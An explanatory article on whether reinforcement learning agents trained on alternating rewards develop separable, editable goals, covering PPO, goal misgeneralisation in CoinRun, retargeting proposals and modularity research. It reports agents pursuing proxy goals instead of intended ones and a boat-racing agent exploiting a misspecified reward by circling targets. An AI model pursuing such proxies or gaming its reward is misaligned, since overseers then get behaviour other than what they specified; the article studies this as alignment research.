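# Do reinforcement learning agents trained on alternating objectives learn separate, reusable goals?

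## Rewards, policies and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Such agents often behave as though they have a goal, such as reaching a coin, the exit of a maze, or a key of a certain colour. Nobody can say in general where in the agent this apparent goal is located, or whether an engineer could replace it with another. One way to investigate is to alternate the reward during training, giving it first for blue keys, then for purple ones, then for blue again. An agent that recovers quickly after every switch might keep its goal in one part of its network and its skills in another.

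At each timestep, the agent receives an observation, such as the squares of a grid in front of it, and chooses an action. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions. It is now usually a neural network, whose numerical weights store everything the agent has learned. An episode is one run of the game, which ends when the agent wins, dies or runs out of time. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. The objective is the reward scheme used during a stretch of training.

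### How PPO changes a network

The key-collecting agents, and most of the other game-playing agents described below, learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms of its kind.

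PPO trains two networks, or one network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic receives the same observation and predicts how much return is still to come. PPO uses these predictions during training to judge the actor's choices. If the critic predicted 0.5 from some position and the agent went on to collect 0.9, the actions in between did better than expected, and PPO should make them more likely. How much better or worse than expected an action turns out is called its advantage. PPO estimates the advantage at every timestep by combining the rewards that followed with the critic's predictions for later positions.

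One iteration then runs as follows.

1. The current policy plays for a fixed number of timesteps, usually in many copies of the environment at once, while the program records every observation, action and reward.
2. The program uses the critic to estimate the advantage of each recorded action.
3. It splits the records into small batches and goes through them several times. Each batch nudges the actor's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. The critic's weights move too, to shrink the squared error of its predictions.
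4. The updated policy replaces the old one, and the program collects fresh data.

The delicate step is the third. Reusing the same records several times saves a great deal of play, but with the older policy-gradient methods it often produced destructively large changes to the policy. PPO's remedy is to compare the new policy with the one that gathered the data. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it, and let $A_t$ be the estimated advantage. PPO adjusts the actor to maximise the average of

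$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the clip coefficient. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose "pick up" with probability 0.20. If picking up had a positive advantage, the formula gives credit for raising that probability as far as 0.24 and nothing for going further. If the advantage was negative, the credit stops at 0.16. This is a missing incentive rather than a hard limit, since a change made for the sake of one action can still drag the probability of another past the line. Taking the minimum has one more effect: when a probability has moved in the harmful direction, the clip does not apply, and the formula still pulls it back.

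Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clip coefficient of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1, and 0.70 with 0.3. With no clip and no other penalty, the average fell to −0.39. It was negative because the unclipped method did far worse than a random policy on one task.

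Two features of this procedure matter for agents whose objective keeps changing. First, the clip applies separately to each iteration, and each iteration starts from the policy produced by the previous one. An action whose probability grows by the full 20% each time goes from 0.10 to about 0.62 in ten iterations, so a low clip coefficient slows a change of behaviour but does not prevent it. Second, the reward affects the weights only through the advantages and the critic's prediction targets. PPO does not directly encode a goal such as "blue key" in the network. If the trained agent contains anything that can properly be called a goal, it emerged through gradient descent because it happened to raise the return.

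### Three things called a goal

The word "goal" has at least three meanings here, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun, a platform game that is useful for distinguishing them. A program generates each new level. The agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far end, which is the only source of reward.

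A rule in the game's code defines the training reward, which the agent receives when it touches the coin. The reward is part of the environment, and the agent can run without it after training.

The behavioural goal is the outcome that the agent's actions tend towards across many situations. An observer has to infer it from those actions, but on ordinary CoinRun levels the observer cannot tell "get the coin" from "get to the right-hand end", because both goals would produce the same movements.

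A goal representation is a part of the agent's weights or activations that determines which outcome it pursues. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "internally-represented goals" for a similar concept, which covers both learned models of the reward and less explicit representations that play a similar role. An agent can have a behavioural goal without a goal representation. For example, an agent that only follows reflexes such as "jump if there is a gap, otherwise press right" would reach the right-hand end of nearly every level, but no part of it represents the right-hand end, and no part could be edited to send it to the coin instead.

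### The coin and the wall

Researchers had worried since at least 2016 that a learning system might acquire a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning, and the name "goal misgeneralization", date from 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million timesteps, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then put the coin at random reachable places, the agent still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

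Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent out of distribution, in kinds of situations absent from training, but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. They also defined goal misgeneralisation formally by comparing two explanations of a recorded path, either that it came from something optimising some reward or that it came from an arbitrary rule for reacting to observations. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns low reward in the new environment but the optimising explanation fits better. In a small gridworld with hand-built paths, they calculated a probability above 0.999 that a path to the wrong square came from an optimiser, against about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. The calculation is intractable for anything much larger, so in CoinRun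 the diagnosis rests on watching the agent and naming a plausible proxy, meaning an outcome that accompanied the reward in training.

Langosco and colleagues reduced this failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The agent then went for the coin far more reliably at test, and more randomisation helped further. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so it may have had a weak preference for the coin.

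A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found a slightly different result: an agent trained with the coin fixed at the end earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two groups differ on this small point but agree on the main effect and how to prevent it. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

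Agents also learned unintended goals in games other than CoinRun. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. A variant of the maze bears more directly on the question of coloured keys. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials (excluding those in which the red line blocked the way), although the reward had not favoured colour over shape. In a third game, which rewarded only opening chests, keys were scarce during training and the agent learned to hoard them. When keys became plentiful, it still made detours to collect every one before opening the last chest.

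For locating a goal, the most useful result is that the CoinRun agent's actor and critic seem to have learned different things. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its predicted return was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned a proxy too, and the likely candidate was the end wall, where the coin had always been. To test whether the actor shared this proxy, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor that sought the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, although the critic's predicted return peaked just before the wall.

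So the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though the two shared most of their image-processing layers and trained on the same data. A researcher who found "wall" clearly encoded in the critic and changed that encoding would have no reason to expect the trained agent to behave differently, because only the actor chooses actions. The permeable wall test shows that "go to the wall" is a poor description of what the actor does, but it cannot distinguish an actor that represents a destination from one that has only acquired a strong habit of pressing right.

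### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind defined goal misgeneralisation more broadly, so that it applies to any learning system. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing that task if it does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. They stated that the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, and they called their account of capability provisional.

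By that standard, an agent that relearns "collect blue" in a fraction of the time it first needed is capable of collecting blue keys throughout, including during the phases that reward purple ones. The standard does not specify what inside the network makes the quick tuning possible.

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with a badly specified reward, but the two need different fixes. In OpenAI's example of a bad specification, a boat-racing game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The fix in that case is to change the reward. The CoinRun agent's reward was exactly what the designers intended, but the agent does badly by it because the training levels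 supported several goals equally well.

Shah and colleagues described a clearer case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept receiving penalties, even though its observations included its reward. More varied training is the obvious remedy, and it worked in CoinRun, but the designer has to guess beforehand which features of the training environment will later change. Shah and colleagues also cautioned that they had built many of their examples to fail, so the examples give little idea of how common the problem is.

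Later papers have kept the 2022 usage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the idea with the same coin example, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the original definition.

### Why a separable goal would matter

If an agent has learned the wrong goal, the usual fix is to retrain it on better data, which may not work. A more direct fix would be to change the goal inside the network. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed this for AI systems in general under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, designers would find the system's internal concept of what they want and the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target, then make that concept the target. Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the problem of a system learning a different goal from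 the one its training specified, because the designers would set the goal directly.

Retargeting here means changing what an agent pursues by editing its internals, without further training. It leaves two practical problems. The first is finding the goal, which requires that some part of the network determines what the agent pursues and can be changed without damaging the agent's other abilities. The second is writing the right goal, which means deciding what the agent should pursue and expressing it in the network's code. Only the coding is hard for a key-collecting agent, but both steps are hard for a powerful system. Wentworth himself doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

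*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that the system has a usable internal concept of the intended target, and that training produces a general-purpose search that will work towards any target it is given. Commenters mostly criticised the second assumption. One objected that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A system might compare ten plans and pick the best, but most of the intelligence would then lie in how it came up with those ten, so changing the criterion for choosing among them would achieve little. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which does search but relies on a great deal of knowledge about which positions win. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever holds, that knowledge would be of no use, and its tables of solved endgames would have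 to be recomputed.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination in a maze. He also noted that people take on new tasks all the time and work out how to do them, which suggests that something in them accepts new targets. His first critic came to see such a design as plausible, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

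How much skill an agent keeps when its goal changes thus depends heavily on how similar the goals are. Blue and purple keys are about as far from the Stockfish case as possible, because turning, walking and avoiding obstacles are the same for either colour. A key-collecting agent is therefore a good place to look for a separable goal, but a poor test of the assumption about search, because a small network could store the target colour in one place and feed it to fixed reflexes for approaching objects. Editing the stored colour would then redirect the agent without the agent ever doing any search.

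## An agent trained to collect two colours of key in turn

In 2024, CatGoddess, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, trained an agent to collect two colours of key in turn. CatGoddess wanted to find the part of the network that sets the agent's goal and edit it, as Wentworth had proposed. Ideally, the edited agent would collect keys of a colour that training had never favoured. The write-up covers only the first stage, training an agent likely to have an editable goal. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, dates the write-up to 28 August 2024 and still showed no comments on it in June 2026, so nobody had challenged the result or reported repeating it there. CatGoddess also published the code, with a warning that it was very messy.

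### The grid and the two reward schemes

CatGoddess made the environment by combining two games from MiniGrid, a library of small tile worlds that Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues described in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023). In the first game, which the Farama Foundation, MiniGrid's maintainer, describes in *Fetch*, a line of text names the object the agent must pick up, and picking up the wrong one ends the episode with no reward. In the second, *Dynamic Obstacles*, the agent crosses a room of moving obstacles and receives a reward of −1 if it hits one. Success in either game gives a reward of $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{step limit})$, which is nearly 1 for a quick success and much lower for a slow one.

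The combined game takes place on a 4x4 grid containing the agent, three keys and a grey ball that moves in a random direction at every timestep. Their starting positions are random in each episode. One key is always blue, one is always purple, and the third is some other colour. The agent can turn, step forward and pick things up. It sees a 5x5 patch of squares in front of it, which is wider than the grid, but it cannot see behind it.

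The network receives the observation in one-hot form, with a separate input for each possible property of a square, set to 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. MiniGrid has a tool for this, which the Farama Foundation documents in *Action Bonus*. The tool uses 20 inputs per square: 11 for the kind of object, six for its colour and three for its state. If CatGoddess's own version uses the same layout, the whole observation is 500 zeros and ones.

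Under the purple objective, the agent receives close to 1 for picking up the purple key, slightly less if it takes longer, and 0.1 for picking up either of the other keys. The blue objective swaps purple and blue. Under both, hitting the ball gives −1, running out of time gives 0, and the episode ends when the agent picks up any key. Fetch gives no reward for picking up a wrong object. Here, the 0.1 means that even an agent with no preference between colours benefits from walking to a key and avoiding the ball under either objective.

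### Training in short phases

The actor and critic are separate networks, whereas the CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their layers. Both networks are dense, meaning that every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The actor has four layers and the critic has three, and each hidden layer has 128 units.

Training alternates between phases, each with a single objective. A phase consists of 15 rollouts, which are rounds of play that gather data for PPO. In each rollout, 32 copies of the game run for 512 timesteps each, yielding 16,384 transitions (records of an observation, an action and what followed), or 245,760 per phase. After each rollout, PPO goes through the data eight times, splitting it into four batches of 4,096 transitions on each pass. It updates the weights after every batch, so there are 32 updates per rollout and 480 per phase. CatGoddess saved a checkpoint,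 a copy of the actor's weights, at the end of every phase.

After the agent's initial learning, its average return on the current objective, whether blue or purple, generally rose during each phase to a peak between 0.9 and 0.95. When an objective came back after a phase of the other one, its return started low and climbed again. At first, the agent needed more than 15 rollouts to reach about 0.9 on either objective, so an untrained network cannot learn the task within a single phase, although an experienced one can recover it in that time.

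CatGoddess found similar results with all ten random seeds. In some runs the agent's performance dropped after it had mastered both objectives, but it recovered within a few phases. In one run the drop began at the very end of training, too late to see whether the agent would recover. CatGoddess did not consider this a serious problem, since the checkpoints from before the drop were still usable.

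The result required tuning. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, had to have a particular value, and the numbers of game copies and timesteps had to be large enough. Making the networks bigger often did not help. CatGoddess also thought it important to lower the clip coefficient to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. CatGoddess chose 0.2, the value that also scored best in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, but did not systematically test how narrow the range of workable settings is. The ten seeds therefore show that the result does not depend on a lucky initial network, but they are much weaker evidence of how often alternating objectives would produce quick recovery in an agent whose settings had not been tuned for it.

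### What the drops could reveal

An average return combines several kinds of success and failure, so it is easier to interpret alongside the returns that simple behaviours would earn. The figures below are based on a reward of 0.95 for collecting the right key, which is what MiniGrid's formula gives when the agent uses about 5.6% of its time limit.

| What the agent does in every episode | Average return |
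|---|---|
| Picks up the right key | 0.95 |
| Picks up blue or purple with equal probability | 0.525 |
| Picks up one of the three keys at random | 0.38 |
| Picks up a wrong key | 0.10 |
| Runs out of time | 0 |
| Hits the ball | −1 |

The agent makes few errors at the peaks. An average of 0.9 means that it picks up a wrong key in about 6% of episodes if it never hits the ball, or hits the ball in about 2.6% if it never picks up a wrong key.

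The low returns between the peaks are harder to interpret, because different behaviours can produce the same average. A return near 0.1 at the start of a blue phase suggests that the agent still walks competently to the purple key, but an agent that hits the ball in 20% of episodes and otherwise picks up keys at random averages almost the same, about 0.11. Counting how many episodes end with each colour of key, with a collision or with a timeout would distinguish the two. A return near 0.38 may mean that the agent is picking up keys regardless of colour. A return below zero must involve collisions, and hence some loss of skill.

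The previous peak almost entirely determines the return in the first rollout of a phase. PPO has not yet updated the actor under the new objective, so this rollout scores the old checkpoint on the other colour. Suppose the purple phase ended with a return between 0.9 and 0.95. Whether the few failures are all blue keys or all collisions, the same actor must earn between roughly 0.07 and 0.15 on blue. Any agent that has learned the previous objective well will therefore show a deep initial drop, whether or not it has a separate internal goal. If a valley in the plotted returns is much shallower than this, the plotted point probably includes episodes from after some of the updates.

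The change in return after this point is more informative. If the agent's skills survive the switch and only its choice of key changes, the return should climb directly from about 0.1, passing 0.525 when the agent is equally likely to choose blue or purple. If PPO first trains the agent to avoid keys, or disrupts its walking and dodging, the return should fall below 0.1 before it rises. CatGoddess described the return at the start of a phase only as low and did not break it down by how the episodes ended.

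### Why the switch lies in the weights

A single policy could do well on both objectives if its observations showed which one was in force. In ordinary MiniGrid games they would, because they include a written instruction. A programmer can remove the text and leave only the picture, as the Farama Foundation's manual explains in *Wrapper*. CatGoddess's agent receives only the 5x5 view, so its training is uncued, meaning that nothing in the observation shows whether blue or purple keys currently earn more reward. The layouts don't show this either, since they come from the same distribution in both phases.

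The reward is the only remaining clue to what a key is worth, but the agent gets it only by picking up the key, which ends the episode. An agent with a memory lasting across episodes could use that reward to choose better next time. A dense network of this kind has no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on its weights and the current observation.

How well could one fixed policy do, then? Let $b$, $p$ and $k$ be the probabilities that it ends an episode with the blue key, the purple key and the third key. Ignoring collisions, its expected return is $0.95b + 0.1(p + k)$ under the blue objective and $0.95p + 0.1(b + k)$ under the purple one. The average of the two is

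$$0.525\,(b + p) + 0.1\,k$$

The three probabilities add up to at most 1, so this average cannot exceed 0.525. An agent that always picks up the blue key reaches this limit by earning 0.95 on one objective and 0.1 on the other. An agent that chooses blue or purple with equal probability reaches it by earning 0.525 on both. Even if the right key gave a reward of 1, the limit would be only 0.55. CatGoddess's agent peaked above 0.9 on both objectives, so its policy must differ between the end of a blue phase and the end of a purple one, and the difference must be in the actor's weights.

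PPO's procedure may explain this change. Suppose an agent that collects purple keys has just entered a blue phase. Its critic still predicts a return of about 0.95, but the purple key now gives only 0.1, so picking it up has an advantage of roughly −0.85 and becomes less likely. Picking up the blue key by accident gives about 0.95, which matches the prediction, so its advantage is near zero. The blue key gets a large positive advantage only after the critic's prediction falls. The critic therefore has to adjust in every phase along with the actor.

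Even with the clip, 15 rollouts can change the agent's behaviour a lot. An action whose probability rises by 20% with each rollout becomes about 15 times as likely over a phase, and one whose probability falls by 20% each time ends at about 3.5% of its starting value. An agent that would pick up a blue key in front of it with probability 0.05 could therefore reach about 0.77 by the end of the phase, but one that started at 0.001 would reach only 0.015. This calculation is rough, partly because making purple pickups less likely makes other actions more likely. Still, it suggests that quick recovery depends partly on the agent never becoming too unlikely to pick up the other colour. Weight decay may have helped for this reason, since smaller weights tend to keep probabilities away from 0 and 1, but CatGoddess did not test this.

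### A switch that needs no goal module

Because the game treats the two colours alike apart from the reward, a small edit can always turn a purple collector into a blue one, whatever its network has learned. With MiniGrid's one-hot layout and all seven of the library's actions, the actor would have about 98,000 weights. For each of the 25 visible squares, one input is set to 1 when the object there is purple and another when it is blue. Each of these inputs feeds 128 units in the first layer, which makes 3,200 weights for each colour. If these two sets of weights are swapped, the edited actor responds to blue keys exactly as the original responded to purple ones, and earns the same return on the blue objective as the original earned on purple. The swap changes only about 6.5% of the weights.

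The same trick works for a colour that the agent was never trained to collect. CatGoddess hoped eventually to produce an agent that would pick up, for example, yellow keys. Exchanging the purple and yellow inputs of a purple collector would make it collect yellow keys in any episode where the third key is yellow. But the trick would work equally well on a network of interacting reflexes with no goal representation, because it changes only how the network receives colours. Collecting yellow keys after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit located a goal representation. Nor does this show that PPO makes the same exchange during training, since its updates can alter any layer and may produce the blue policy in a different way.

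Whether such an exchange counts as changing the goal depends on a distinction between beliefs and values that CatGoddess had drawn earlier, in a discussion of a network that looked for cheese in mazes. The discussion appears on LessWrong's page *All of CatGoddess's Comments + Replies*. The maze researchers had found a part of the network that they could edit to send the agent elsewhere, and they described it as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. CatGoddess asked whether it merely encoded the agent's belief about where the cheese was. Editing beliefs might redirect a simple agent, CatGoddess argued, but reliable control over a clever agent making complicated plans would require access to something more like its values.

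TurnTrout, one of the maze researchers, replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is does count as changing its motivation. On this view, a motivation is shorthand for whatever computation draws the agent towards a target, and that computation will always consist of steps that do not look like motivation by themselves. The colour exchange would therefore retarget the key agent by TurnTrout's standard, but by CatGoddess's it would only make the agent mistake one colour for another. CatGoddess's stricter standard seems more useful for the key experiment, because under TurnTrout's the experiment is guaranteed to succeed before anyone has looked inside the network.

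### From quick recovery to a modular goal

CatGoddess took the quick recovery as a sign that some internal structure survives from one phase to the next and helps with both objectives. CatGoddess then guessed that the networks are modular in an intuitive sense, with parts that each do one job and depend little on the rest. Finally, CatGoddess hypothesised that the actor has a modular goal representation, because only the reward scheme differs between the phases. CatGoddess acknowledged how speculative the later conclusions were.

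The first of these conclusions is well supported, because an experienced agent recovers within 15 rollouts what a new one cannot learn in that time. But the surviving structure could consist entirely of skills such as walking to a key and dodging the ball, and it could be in either the actor or the critic. An experiment by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues gives some reason to consider the critic. They trained a PPO agent to go to a named object in MiniGrid, then copied parts of it into an agent learning the same task in a three-dimensional world. They measured the benefit by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster or better. When the copied weights could still change during training, copying only the critic increased this area by 4.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Copying only the actor reduced it by 8.9%, with a standard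 deviation of 14.4. Although the results vary widely, and the two worlds differ in appearance far more than the blue and purple phases do, they illustrate that a copied critic can help an agent learn even without the old actor.

The inference that the agent has learned a modular goal is much less secure. Because only the reward differs between phases, we can tell what the change in the actor achieves, but not how the network implements it. The change might be concentrated in a few weights that encode the target colour, or it might consist of small adjustments across all four layers that produce a slightly different habit for each arrangement of keys. Both would produce the same peaks and valleys, and the agent could learn either quickly if it already knew how to reach a key.

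CatGoddess next planned to look for the goal in the saved checkpoints and, if editing the weights to produce a yellow-key collector proved too difficult, to confirm the goal's location another way. Another option was to transfer the goal part of one checkpoint into another, so that the second would pursue the first one's colour. The 2024 write-up reports no attempt at either approach, and CatGoddess's LessWrong page listed no follow-up as of April 2026. However, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes transplanting small sets of weights in a different agent.

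## Why changing objectives might produce modules

CatGoddess's guess that the agent's network had become modular has a precedent in biology. Living things consist largely of parts with distinct jobs, such as hearts and livers, but networks that evolve in a computer usually do not. In these simulations, the networks that perform best in each generation leave the most copies, with random mutations. If the goal never changes, the result is normally a tangle in which no group of connections has a recognisable job. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to tangled solutions far outnumbering modular ones and usually performing slightly better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because there is almost always some mutation that improves performance by connecting one module to another.

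The hypothesis of modularly varying goals is that natural environments counteract this by changing the overall task while keeping its sub-problems the same. An animal in a new habitat may need to eat different food but breathe exactly as before. If separate parts handle eating and breathing, evolution can adapt one without disturbing the other. John Wentworth brought the idea to readers interested in AI alignment in *Evolution of Modularity*, some years before he proposed retargeting. As an example of the opposite case, he gave the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell. It has had nearly the same job throughout its history, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

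Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, cited a finding that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But they added that nobody knows how many natural environments vary modularly, or whether they do so often enough to matter.

For the key-collecting agent, the constant sub-problems would be recognising keys, walking to them and avoiding the ball. Only the choice of colour varies. If the hypothesis holds for such agents, alternating the objectives should produce a network with a small part that makes this choice and a larger part that does everything else.

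### Logic circuits with alternating goals

The evidence for the hypothesis began with Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, simple components that output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. One goal was to compute

$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

from four inputs, where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal replaced the AND with an OR. Both goals therefore contain the same two sub-problems, the XORs, and differ only in how they combine the answers.

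Under the constant AND goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit of 10 gates with no separate modules. When the goal switched between AND and OR every 20 generations, evolution typically produced an 11-gate circuit with three modules, two that each computed one XOR and a third that combined the results. After each switch, mutations that rewired the modules spread quickly through the population. The modular circuit needed an extra gate, but evolution could adapt it to the other goal without evolving the XORs again. Switching between unrelated goals usually produced neither modules nor good performance.

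In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found that changing goals could also greatly reduce the number of generations that an initially random population needed to reach a given goal. The effect was largest when the goals varied modularly. In the logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a constant goal. So if one goal took ten times as long as another to reach without alternation, its speed-up from alternation was about five times as large.

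This speed-up is different from the quick recovery in CatGoddess's experiment. The circuit researchers compared how long a population with alternating goals and one without took to solve a problem for the first time. CatGoddess compared an experienced agent's return to an objective with a new agent's first attempt at it. A network could recover old objectives quickly even if alternation had slowed its initial learning.

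### A linear model with an exact solution

To find out why alternation works, Kashtan and colleagues simplified the evolving system to a single matrix, $A$, which turns a list of input numbers $v$ into a list of output numbers $Av$. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the strength with which input $j$ affects output $i$. A goal specifies the output $u$ the system should produce for a given input $v$. The matrix is modular if its nonzero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

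Fitness is a benefit minus a cost. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, give the formula as

$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon\lVert A\rVert^2 - \lVert AV - U\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $V$ are the goal's inputs and the columns of $U$ are the desired outputs. The last term penalises wrong outputs. The middle term is the cost, equal to the sum of the squared entries multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$. It favours small entries in much the same way as the weight decay in CatGoddess's training. The matrix climbs the slope of this fitness function, so the model resembles gradient descent more closely than it resembles natural selection, although the researchers found similar results with a genetic algorithm.

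In an example with two inputs and two outputs, the first goal is to turn $v = (1, 1)$ into $u = (1, 1)$. For the first output, this requires $a_{11} + a_{12} = 1$, which has a line of solutions. The penalty on squared entries is smallest at $a_{11} = a_{12} = 0.5$, where the squares add up to 0.5, compared with 1 for the modular solution, $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{12} = 0$. The same applies to the second output, so the best matrix for this goal has 0.5 in every entry, and both inputs affect both outputs.

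The second goal is to turn $(1, -1)$ into $(1, -1)$. The first output is correct when $a_{11} - a_{12} = 1$, and the cost is lowest when $a_{11} = 0.5$ and $a_{12} = -0.5$. This solution is also non-modular, so neither goal alone leads to modules.

Under the first goal, the slope of the fitness function makes the sum $a_{11} + a_{12}$ approach 1 at a rate of $2(2 + \varepsilon)$, while the difference $a_{11} - a_{12}$ shrinks towards 0 at a rate of only $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the sum settles about 200 times as fast as the difference. The second goal reverses their roles: the difference quickly approaches 1 and the sum slowly shrinks. If the goals alternate often enough, each phase fixes one quantity and ends before the other has changed much. With a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, the only possible values are $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{12} = 0$. The second output works the same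 way, except that its difference approaches −1. Starting from zero and ignoring the small cost, one phase of each goal gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The last matrix is the identity matrix, which copies each input to its own output. It lies where the two lines of solutions cross, so it satisfies both goals, and a system that reaches it needs no further change when the goal switches. Its penalty is twice that of the best matrix for either goal alone, so the modules last only while the goals keep alternating. If one goal becomes permanent, the matrix drifts back to the non-modular solution with the lower penalty over a time of about $1/\varepsilon$.

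The two lines cross at right angles here, so two phases are enough. In general, each phase multiplies the remaining distance to the crossing point by the cosine of the angle between the lines, so at 60 degrees each phase halves the distance. The model also works with larger matrices, provided the goals together contain enough independent inputs to leave only one solution.

This explanation depends on both goals sharing a solution, which need not be modular. Kashtan and colleagues pointed out that some sets of goals share a non-modular solution, and alternating between those goals quickly leads to it. In the linear model, alternation supplies information that one goal lacks, much as a second equation does when there are two unknowns, but the choice of goals determines whether the solution is modular.

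In another case, the goals had slightly different modular solutions, 0.1 apart in one example. Alternating between the goals first produced the general modular structure, and the matrix then moved back and forth between the two solutions. This is closer to what the key agent has to do, because its weights must change with every switch.

### Two colours and no common solution

No fixed policy can do well on both of the key agent's objectives, because the correct key for the same view changes with the phase. In the linear model, this corresponds to one input $v$ with two desired outputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The two lines of solutions are parallel, so no solution produces both outputs.

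The 2009 paper does not include this case, but extending its equations is straightforward. Suppose that $A$ has learned the first objective, so $Av = u_1$, and the objective then switches to $u_2$. Ignoring the cost, the slope of the fitness function is $2(u_2 - Av)v^T$. Every small step is therefore a multiple of the same matrix, and the steps stop when $Av = u_2$. The total change is

$$\Delta A = \frac{(u_2 - u_1)\,v^T}{|v|^2}$$

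This is a rank-one change, meaning that every row of $\Delta A$ is a multiple of $v^T$. It alters the weight from every input that is not zero in $v$ to every output on which the objectives differ. For example, let $v = (1, 1)$, and let the two outputs represent preferences for the blue and the purple key. If the desired outputs are $(1, 0)$ in a blue phase and $(0, 1)$ in a purple one, switching from blue to purple lowers both weights to the first output by 0.5 and raises both weights to the second by 0.5. The next switch reverses this, so no modules form however many times the objectives alternate. With very rapid switching, the matrix settles near one that produces $(0.5, 0.5)$, which satisfies neither objective.

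An example with a single input exaggerates how widely the change spreads. Suppose there are three inputs: the direction of the blue key, the direction of the purple key and the direction of an obstacle. Each is independently −1 for left or +1 for right, and the output is the direction to turn. The best weights might be $(1, 0, -1)$ for blue and $(0, 1, -1)$ for purple, since the agent should turn away from the obstacle whichever key it is collecting. Switching objectives then changes only the two colour weights. But an agent trained only on blue would also end up with $(1, 0, -1)$, so the division between colour and obstacle comes from the task rather than from alternation.

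The linear model therefore gives no reason to expect alternating key colours to create a module. The logic circuits provide a better argument, because their goals also conflict. Whenever exactly one of the two XORs is true, AND requires an output of 0 and OR requires 1. This happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so no single circuit could satisfy both goals, yet modules still evolved. Unlike a single matrix, a circuit has intermediate steps. It can compute the XORs first and combine them later, so switching goals needs to change only the later part.

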